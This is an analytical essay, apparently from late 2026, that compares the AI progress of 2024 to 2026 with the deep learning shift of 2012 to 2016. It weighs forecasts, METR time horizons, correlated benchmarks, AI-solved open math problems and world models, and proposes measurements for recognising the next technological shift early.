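The sceptics were most wrong about capability. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini admits that between about 2018 and 2021 he regarded language models as toys that might help with a few specific tasks. He kept this view through the release of three models that he now calls groundbreaking. Many other researchers also underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium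 Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Hanson's pipe comparison was a fairly good description of deep learning in 2016, and older methods generally kept winning on tables of company data for years. He missed that the cost of each new use could fall. A company no longer needs its own large dataset and a team of specialists to try a language model on a small task, the equivalent of a small pipe in his comparison.

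Hanson's revenue test now gives a mixed result. According to Todd, by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI developers that sell access to their own models, were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. Anthropic's rate rose from $3 billion a year in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025) to about $65 billion in September 2026, a 22-fold increase in sixteen months. These are huge new revenue streams by ordinary standards, but $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and Hanson was asking about a change worth a substantial fraction of it.

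The range of uses is harder to judge. In mid-2025 OpenAI earned more than two thirds of the revenue of companies built around AI, but a few sellers can serve many kinds of customer, as power companies do. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which suggests real but limited adoption.

No bust came in the ten years after Hanson's post. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines one as at least two of three things happening by the end of 2026: OpenAI's yearly revenue is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres is below $8.5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both earned many times those amounts, so the person who bet on a crash has lost. A bust could still come. In August 2026, *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) reported a warning from the bank's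 researchers. But a crash now would mainly show that investors had paid too much, and it would not show that deep learning helps only with rare, large problems.

Hanson has been right so far about jobs and growth. Todd, who is much more optimistic about AI, agrees that AI has had no large effect on employment or GDP. Frey and Osborne's estimate could still prove more accurate than it looks now, because the longer of their two horizons runs until 2033.

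| Observer | Capability | Timing | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Right to take rapid, broad progress seriously | Open until 2036 | Not yet on the scale he described |
| Hanson | Too pessimistic | Wrong about an early bust; his century is still open but looks much too long | Right so far about jobs and growth |
| Constantin | Fair about the algorithms of 2016, and open about later ones | Gave no date | Made no forecast |
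| Brynjolfsson and Mitchell | Right that the technology would keep improving and spreading | The transformation has been slower than they suggested | Large revenue, but little effect yet on total output |

It is too early to judge Karnofsky's forecast, and even in 2036 a single outcome will be weak evidence about whether 10% was the right number. He thought it entirely possible, and perhaps most likely, that transformative AI would not arrive by then. His reasoning has still held up well. Progress since 2016 has been closer to what he considered possible than to what Hanson considered normal, and anyone who dismissed that possibility would have been badly prepared for it.

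### How later forecasts fared

Todd found that most forecasters were still expecting too little progress from AI by 2025. He scored predictions against about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

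Todd includes his own forecasting mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, and AI reached 53% a year before his deadline. He did better on the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October, while most forecasters expected three hours, which AI reached in April.

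Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual figure. But Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of the year was $225 billion, and he thinks this may prove too high.

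He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress may later double it from 10% to 20% rather than add two points. Constantin had made a related mistake about image recognition in 2017.

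Todd's scores are less decisive than the number of missed forecasts suggests. The forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue all depended on whether the faster trend continued, so anyone who got that wrong would miss all three. The scores also cover only eighteen months, when progress was unusually fast. They are good evidence that recent forecasters were too cautious about capability, but they don't show that those forecasters are too cautious about the economy, where most of them correctly expected little change so soon.

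That disagreement shows no sign of ending. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how far apart the two groups remain, even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may differ more than their beliefs about AI. An economist who has studied electricity expects decades to pass between a technology working and the economy changing. That economist would need to see evidence in output and wages, and would not be persuaded by higher benchmark scores, however many tasks they covered.

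## Do the AI gains of 2024 to 2026 show the same pattern?

Between 2012 and 2016, researchers trained a separate network for almost every task. By 2024 the leading AI companies were each putting most of their effort into one large language model, which they tested on tasks ranging from chemistry to programming. This is the kind of general system that Brundage thought was missing in 2016. Testing one model on many tasks also makes simultaneous gains across them harder to interpret, because when a new model improves twenty scores, all twenty improvements come from the same piece of work.

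### What changed in 2024

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out pages of reasoning before it answers. People now call such systems reasoning models. OpenAI trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards a model's successful attempts. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek explained its own method when it released a rival, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025.

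DeepSeek gave an ordinary language model problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics questions with a known result. The model attempted each problem several times. The training program scored each attempt, compared the score with the group's average, and adjusted the network to make above-average attempts more likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and each right answer earns one point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that a program can check and that the model can already solve occasionally.

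In one version of the experiment, DeepSeek used no human examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, still rose from about 16% to over 70% during training, and its written reasoning grew much longer. OpenAI reported scores of 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o and 74% for o1 on the same contest.

These comparisons favour the new models, which use far more computing on each answer. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by giving models with and without reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem. The models with the extra training did better on a single attempt, but when each model had hundreds of attempts, those without it solved at least as many problems. Reinforcement learning seemed mainly to make models reliably solve problems they could already solve occasionally. That is still very useful, since a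 person with 256 different answers to a hard question usually can't tell which one is right. The models tested were small by the standards of 2026, so the result may not hold for later ones.

### Did progress speed up?

Progress sped up, at least in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

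The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not been training models to work under such tight limits. It also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models appeared, so a real acceleration would have been hard to detect.

One of the measures that sped up comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve:

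P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original software tasks β averaged about 0.6. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of twelve-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work by itself. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a newcomer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

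In March 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year, and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10, so a year of recent progress equals nearly two years at the earlier rate. This is more a lasting change of pace than a sudden jump, and it resembles the faster fall in image recognition errors after AlexNet.

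The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired better people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

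A more serious problem is that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's early estimates were about 5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 40 minutes for o1. Some of the apparent acceleration of 2024 may have come from crossing this easy range, but the growth since then can't have, because it all happened on longer tasks.

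The pace may also depend on a temporary source of computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of AI companies' computing budgets. If a company raises that share from 1% to 50%, it gives reinforcement learning 50 times as much computing power without increasing its total, but the share can't grow 50-fold again. METR's November figures show no slowing yet.

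### Do all the tests measure one thing?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Pairs that tested the same kind of skill and pairs that tested different kinds had similar medians, 0.68 and 0.79, though Epoch AI's text is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which group.

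Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation and had positive weights on every major benchmark. This is what one would expect if each score mostly reflected one general capability. The analysis estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look somewhat neater than it is.

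*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same regularity to place every model and every benchmark on one scale. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. The index is a good summary, but because the method assumes a single scale, it is not separate evidence that one exists. Its units are also partly conventional. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, a five-point gain at the top of such an index needn't be the same improvement as a five-point gain at the bottom.

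Scores on two tests can be highly correlated even when the skills have nothing in common, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose two companies each release one model a year for three years. The first company's models score 20, 50 and 80 on a mathematics test and 24, 54 and 84 on a writing test. The second company's models score 24, 54 and 84 in mathematics and 20, 50 and 80 in writing. Each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing, yet the rank correlation across all six models is 0.83. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

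Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce almost the same scores. In the "deep" world, one ability determines success on all the tasks, so a company that improves it does better on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and companies work on each because customers want them all. Karnofsky's two hypotheses differ in much the same way.

Epoch AI also found a second, weaker pattern in the scores, which is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and the skill did not fully carry over to those weaker areas. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant, so it is at most a hint.

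Other analyses disagree about how many factors there are. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while David Ilić found one. The results probably differ partly because they chose different models and tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) adds that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlation between people's abilities, not the number of abilities they have. A set of models could show a strong general factor on fourteen tests and still be useless at everything the tests leave out.

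Because benchmark scores are correlated, a long table of records is much weaker evidence of breadth than its length suggests. A rough rule from statistics is that n measurements that all correlate with one another at r are equivalent to about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it reported the best score on 19 benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.73, those are equivalent to about 1.3 independent results. If the spread of release dates inflates the correlation and the true figure is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 3.

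AI may also have become a shared cause of its own gains. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, though, companies can now work on many more skills at once, and broad gains could continue even if the skills have little in common.

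### How does progress differ between kinds of task?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, models could handle tasks of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tests of using a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. At a doubling time of four months, a 50-fold gap puts computer use nearly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

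METR found no area in which growth was clearly slowing, which fits the few-methods hypothesis fairly well. But it warned that people tend to build benchmarks for tasks on which they expect progress soon, and that tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. The nine benchmarks covered hardly any of the main skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

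### Mathematics

The most surprising gains of 2026 were in mathematics. The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months before December 2026, 32 were resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. These 32 included the Riemann hypothesis, proved in November by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with unreleased Claude models.

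Half a year therefore brought more than 34 years of progress at the earlier average rate. AlexNet brought three to six years. The ranking may exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a list based on mentions could favour problems that stayed open for a long time, since mathematicians stop discussing a conjecture as an open problem once somebody proves it. The ranking also gives every problem the same weight, although one discovery can settle several related problems. Even if the earlier rate was four problems a year throughout, solving 32 would have taken eight years.

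Most of the rival explanations for broad gains are weak for unsolved math problems. The answers couldn't have leaked into the training data because they didn't exist yet. The baseline was strong, since specialists had tried the problems for decades, and a machine can check a formal proof. The systems also did more than search huge numbers of cases for counterexamples. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

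Selective reporting is easier to assess than usual, because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. On October 6, 2026, it released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372, or about 234, as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others. It had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, so the rate probably depends heavily on which problems the company chooses.

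Moving from one problem to the next took very little work. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. By comparison, Digital Equipment spent 50 person-years on one expert system.

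### Are the problems unrelated?

Mathematicians would consider many of these problems unrelated. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) covers 17 subjects, including number theory (117 problems), geometry and topology (73) and theoretical computer science (57). OpenAI's release included 90 of the 500. One result concerned the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are spaced. Another proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Before 2026, an observer could have inferred almost nothing about progress on one from progress on the other.

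Solutions to very different problems sometimes used the same technique. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a technique he had used several times, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". This is good evidence that the system can carry ideas between distant fields, which is the transfer learning Brundage missed in 2016. By contrast, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, found the proof full of strange constructions she had never seen before.

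All the problems are still alike in ways that suit a language model. Each can be stated completely in writing, and so can its solution. Solving them doesn't require running an experiment or satisfying a customer, and a proof is either valid or not. Results in number theory, topology and computer science are separate pieces of evidence that the method works throughout mathematics, but they are closer to a single piece of evidence that it works on all intellectual tasks, much as the results on fifty Atari games were.

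Easily checked answers aren't enough for rapid progress, even within mathematics. An elliptic curve is a curve defined by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how many independent fractional solutions it has. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have a limit. Mathematicians have long tried to find curves of high rank, and a computer can easily confirm that the solutions are independent. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. This was fast by past standards, but the searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

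### Tasks that are harder to check

If the recent gains came from a general method, they should also appear on tasks that a program can't score. METR's November update included some such tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) concludes that judgment lags behind coding. But Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so progress on them may just be slower.

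Creative writing has no answer key either. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and leading language models to imitate well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models worked only from instructions and examples. When the researchers trained a model further on one author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's versions. The models needed this extra training for each author, as one would expect in Epoch AI's contingent world, though newer models may not need it.

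The results for office work depend on how much of a job the test includes. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covered short assignments from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief. Professionals judged the best model's work at least as good as an expert's in just under half of cases. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave AI agents whole freelance projects, and the best agent finished 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Both figures are now out of date, but the tests were too close together for better models to explain the difference. The shorter assignments came with clear instructions and all the necessary files.

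Similar doubts apply to long tasks inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used models' scores on Epoch AI's general index to estimate the length of task they should complete 80% of the time, then compared the estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on their own work. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Part of the gap must arise because METR's task times reflect newcomers, who might need five hours for a job that takes an employee one, but that could hardly account for a factor of 33. A general index therefore predicts results on other benchmarks much better than it predicts success at ordinary work.

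Robot control gives a more favourable result. In November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis let general-purpose language models operate a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Moving a body has little in common with proving theorems, so the result widens the range of tasks language models can do. In 2015, even robots run by specialist teams were falling over at doors. But there is no earlier trend for language models on this test, and a simulated robot is easier to control than a real one. A simulator can also score success automatically, so the result doesn't show that language models do well where checking is difficult.

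### A new shift, or more of the old one?

| Condition | 2012 to 2016 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same method? | Mostly, in separate networks | Yes, often in a single trained system |
| Unrelated tasks? | Photographs, speech and molecules, yes | Many fields of mathematics and science, but the largest gains are in checkable tasks |
| Within the same few years? | Yes | Yes |
| Above the earlier trend? | Clear for photographs, doubtful for several others | Clear for software and mathematics, unclear elsewhere |
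| Fair baseline? | Good for photographs | Excellent for open problems, mixed for benchmarks because of extra computing |

The recent case is stronger than the 2016 case for deep learning on trend and baseline. The mathematics results of 2026 were further above their earlier trend than any result from that period, and they had a more demanding baseline. The recent case is weaker on the independence of the tasks, because many of the results come from a few systems and many of the tasks have answers that a program can check.

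The recent gains probably belong to the shift that began around 2012. Reasoning models are still deep neural networks, and nearly all of them use the Transformer design of 2017. DeepMind was already using reinforcement learning with an automatic score for Atari games in 2013, and AlphaGo improved by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine who has won. OpenAI and DeepSeek applied the same idea to language models already trained on much of what people have written. Most AI researchers were training neural networks both before and after o1 appeared, so this was not a paradigm shift like the move away from hand-designed descriptions of photographs.

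In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or the result of larger budgets. They rightly suspect that benchmark curves alone can't settle this, but experiments with equal computing could help, as they did for Transformers and the older LSTM design. Yue and colleagues' experiment pointed towards larger budgets. Results on the open problems of 2026 suggest a change in kind, though nobody has reported giving a 2023 model three hours of computing on each of the same 4,000 problems for comparison.

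The move from a general method to a general system is a better candidate for a change in kind. It began with the language models of about 2020, several years before the gains in mathematics, and it answers part of the objection that combining narrow systems could never produce a general one. A single model can now write a proof, repair a program and steer a simulated robot, and trying it on another task often requires only writing the instructions.

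## How could the next shift be recognised early?

A technology is easier to judge in hindsight than when it is new, partly because anyone looking back can choose the tasks that happened to improve. To recognise the next shift early, observers would have to decide which tasks to measure before seeing the results.

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes a way to do this for medical research. The forecaster fixes the date, the candidate topics, the rule for judging them and the score that chance would produce, then seals a list of twenty topics. A topic succeeds if the number of papers on it per year at least triples, to 100 or more, between the year before the list and the third year after it.

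How far a forecasting method beats chance depends on which topics the random choices are drawn from. On data from 2017 to 2022, Gracia's software found 85 successes in 120 choices. It considers only topics that already look promising, and choosing at random from those would have found 26.7, so the software did about three times better than chance. Choosing at random from every topic would have found 1.8, which would make the software look 47 times better. Gracia also developed it knowing the outcomes, so the real test will be six sealed lists that nobody can judge until 2029 or 2030.

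Gracia acknowledges that a fashion can also triple the number of papers on a topic, so technology forecasters should apply the same procedure to benchmark results. Suppose they list 20 unrelated tasks, and 10% of such tasks improve well above their earlier trend in an ordinary three-year period. Chance alone would then produce two such gains on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time. The list should include tasks on which nobody expects progress soon, which existing benchmarks tend to leave out.

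### Six measurements

Even if the number of gains were surprisingly large, observers could not tell from it what caused them, so they need to record more than scores. Deep learning in 2012 would have done much better than expert systems in 1985 on most of these six measurements.

| What to record | Deep learning in 2012 | Expert systems in 1985 | False alarm it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on a varied list of tasks, chosen beforehand | Clear gains on photographs and speech, none yet on Go or translation | Successes on tasks that developers had picked, little on common sense or ordinary English | Counting proposed uses, as with blockchain |
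| Comparison with a well-tuned older method at equal computing power | A large lead on photographs with the same data, but nobody had equalised the computing | Hardly any comparisons | Weak baselines and cheaper computing |
| Transfer cost | Low where labelled data existed | High for finished products | Expert systems |
| Improvement with scale | Promising, but little tested | Poor, since more rules made a system harder to maintain | Kernel methods |
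| Replication by rival groups | Yes for speech, and for photographs a year later | Many companies built systems, but few repeated a measured gain | One team's error, or a success that suits one task |
| Speed at which specialists abandon their old tools | Fast, with most ImageNet entrants switching within a year | Slow, since most systems ran alongside existing software | Enthusiasm among newcomers and investors |

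The replication test requires rival groups to repeat a measured gain. It isn't enough for many companies to be building the technology, since that was also true of expert systems. Rival groups did repeat the gain in speech recognition. In 2012 researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported that deep networks had beaten the older sound-matching models in their own systems.

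The effort needed to transfer a method to a new task is just as easy to misjudge. Observers should measure it on finished products, since prototypes made expert systems look easier to adapt than they were. To see whether specialists are abandoning their tools, observers should follow people who have done well with the old method. These people have the most to lose by switching, whereas newcomers will take up a method because it is fashionable.

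The comparison at equal computing power needs several sizes of system, since many past improvements to language models helped more as computing grew, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Suppose an old method has an error rate of 10% and halves it with every hundredfold increase in computing, while a new one starts at 40% but halves it with every tenfold increase. After a hundredfold increase, the old method is still better, with an error rate of 5% compared with 10%. After a 10,000-fold increase both reach 2.5%, and from then on the new one is better. Comparing how fast the two error rates fall could predict this early, though real trends often change slope before they cross.

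The six measurements can assess a method only after somebody has made it work. In 1985 all six would have missed neural networks, because researchers had not yet shown how useful backpropagation was.

### World models

The most prominent candidate for the next shift is the world model, a system that predicts the consequences of actions. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them.

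Yann LeCun, who built the 1989 network for reading postcodes, has argued since 2022 that machines need a model of the world to reason and plan in it. He says a system can't plan unless it can predict what its actions will do, and that it should learn to predict by observing the world, because text only describes it. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun left Meta to pursue this at his company AMI and considers language models a dead end.

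LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of a future picture instead of every pixel. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers that should keep what matters, such as the position of a cup, and drop details such as reflections on it. Another network predicts how an action will change those numbers. To plan a robot's actions, the program predicts the results of many sequences of actions and picks the sequence whose result is closest to the numbers for a picture of the goal. The robot takes the first action in that sequence, then the program plans again.

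Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, founded World Labs in 2024. In a 2025 essay, she argued that much of human intelligence depends on perceiving and acting in space, which language captures poorly. She wants models that can generate consistent three-dimensional worlds and predict how those worlds respond to actions. According to VentureBeat, World Labs turns a picture or a written description into a scene made of millions of tiny particles. LeCun's design does not generate scenes, so one company's success would provide little evidence about the other's method.

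### What world models had achieved by late 2026

Most of the measured results are in robot control. According to Triggs's *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?* (2026), Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC completed 65 to 80% of tasks that involved picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down in unfamiliar places. These were laboratory tests, done after Meta had adapted the model with video of robots. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the model takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, which is still slow, though a system that generates pictures of the future takes about four minutes.

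Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the fairest comparison in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* They changed what two robot models built on image or video generators had to predict, while keeping the design, data and number of training steps fixed. The scores are success rates on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test with altered versions of familiar tasks.

| Robot model | Learns actions only | Also generates the future scene | Also predicts a summary of the future scene |
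|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 45.6% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| ImageWAM | 61.4% | 65.3% | 80.0% |

Learning to predict the future clearly helped, and as LeCun would expect, the models did better when they didn't have to generate it in full. However, the last column gives the best of several versions that Yu and colleagues tried on the same test, which makes that approach look somewhat better than it is. When FastWAM had to predict the features of its own original video network, it scored only 55.6%, about the same as when it generated video.

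Yu and colleagues then gave the same training to a model that had learned from pictures and text, and it reached 81.1%. Each model had one attempt at each of 1,506 tasks, so the difference of about one point from ImageWAM could easily be due to chance. This result counts against the view that world models will replace language models, because a model descended from language models gained just as much from learning to predict. Learning to predict may turn out to be an addition to the current method.

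Other groups have found similar but smaller benefits. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) reports "modest but consistent" gains in simulation and on real robots, which held for models of different sizes. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) finds that adding world modelling generally helped models that had not been trained on robot data, but models that had been trained on it needed the new part to be kept more separate.

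Long plans are harder than short ones because small errors build up over many steps while the number of possible action sequences grows, as *H-JEPA* (2026) explains. It proposes making a rough plan over long periods and filling in the details over short ones, which worked better than planning at a single level and took much less computing. But better prediction may not be enough, because *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) cites research in which long plans failed even with a perfect world model, since the program could not search through enough possible plans. This is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described in 1973, and it suggests that LeCun's argument leaves out an important part of planning.

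蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, reports a more basic objection from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. She says researchers have not settled what such a model should represent, or shown that representing physical reality would produce general intelligence. Mitchell agrees that language models often make mistakes about space. In a 2024 study, a model trained on directions for New York taxi journeys gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. This result supports LeCun and Li, although a network trained only on taxi routes is a poor guide to current language models, which can already operate a simulated robot.

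Investors have been much more enthusiastic than the results alone justify. World Labs and AMI each raised about $1 billion in early 2026, according to the technology newsletter *TECH-EXTRA*, and neither sells a mature product. Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude?*, notes that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent all released world models within two weeks in April. The shared label does not show that the three companies replicated a result. *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of TechCrunch reporting, says that secrecy at the leading companies stops outsiders from checking their work.

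Judged by the six measurements, world models have been compared fairly with other methods and the results partly replicated, but only in robot control. Fortune (2026) describes companies that hope to use them for video games and weather forecasting, and AMI has a partner in health care. These are proposed uses, like those of blockchain. The evidence of a shift would be much stronger if one design beat well-tuned specialist systems at robot control, driving and weather forecasting within a few years.

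Another candidate is continual learning, the ability of a system to keep learning from its work after its developers have finished training it. Language models can use notes from earlier sessions, but their networks usually stay the same until a developer trains them again, and that training can damage skills they already have. To test for progress, researchers could give one system a long series of unrelated jobs and record whether each new job takes less instruction than the last, and whether the system can still do the first one. If both happened, the work needed to adapt a system to a new task would fall for many tasks at once.

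### Could breadth come too late?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that the next shift might come with almost no warning. He thinks the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, uses a fairly simple learning procedure that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. A machine that used it could eventually work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guessed this was probably 5 to 25 years away.

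Byrnes expects the new method to look unimpressive for most of its development. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas the new method would have to learn almost everything for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. Getting such a program to play as well as a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. The method would also attract little money or attention until it could do something language models couldn't. Byrnes thinks that from then on, it might need at most 30 person-years of research, over at most two years, to surpass people at everything.

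If he is right, performance on a list of unrelated tasks would stay flat for years and then improve on almost all of them within months. Tests could miss the change while it was happening, because a system that keeps learning may fail a test one week and work out how to pass it the next.

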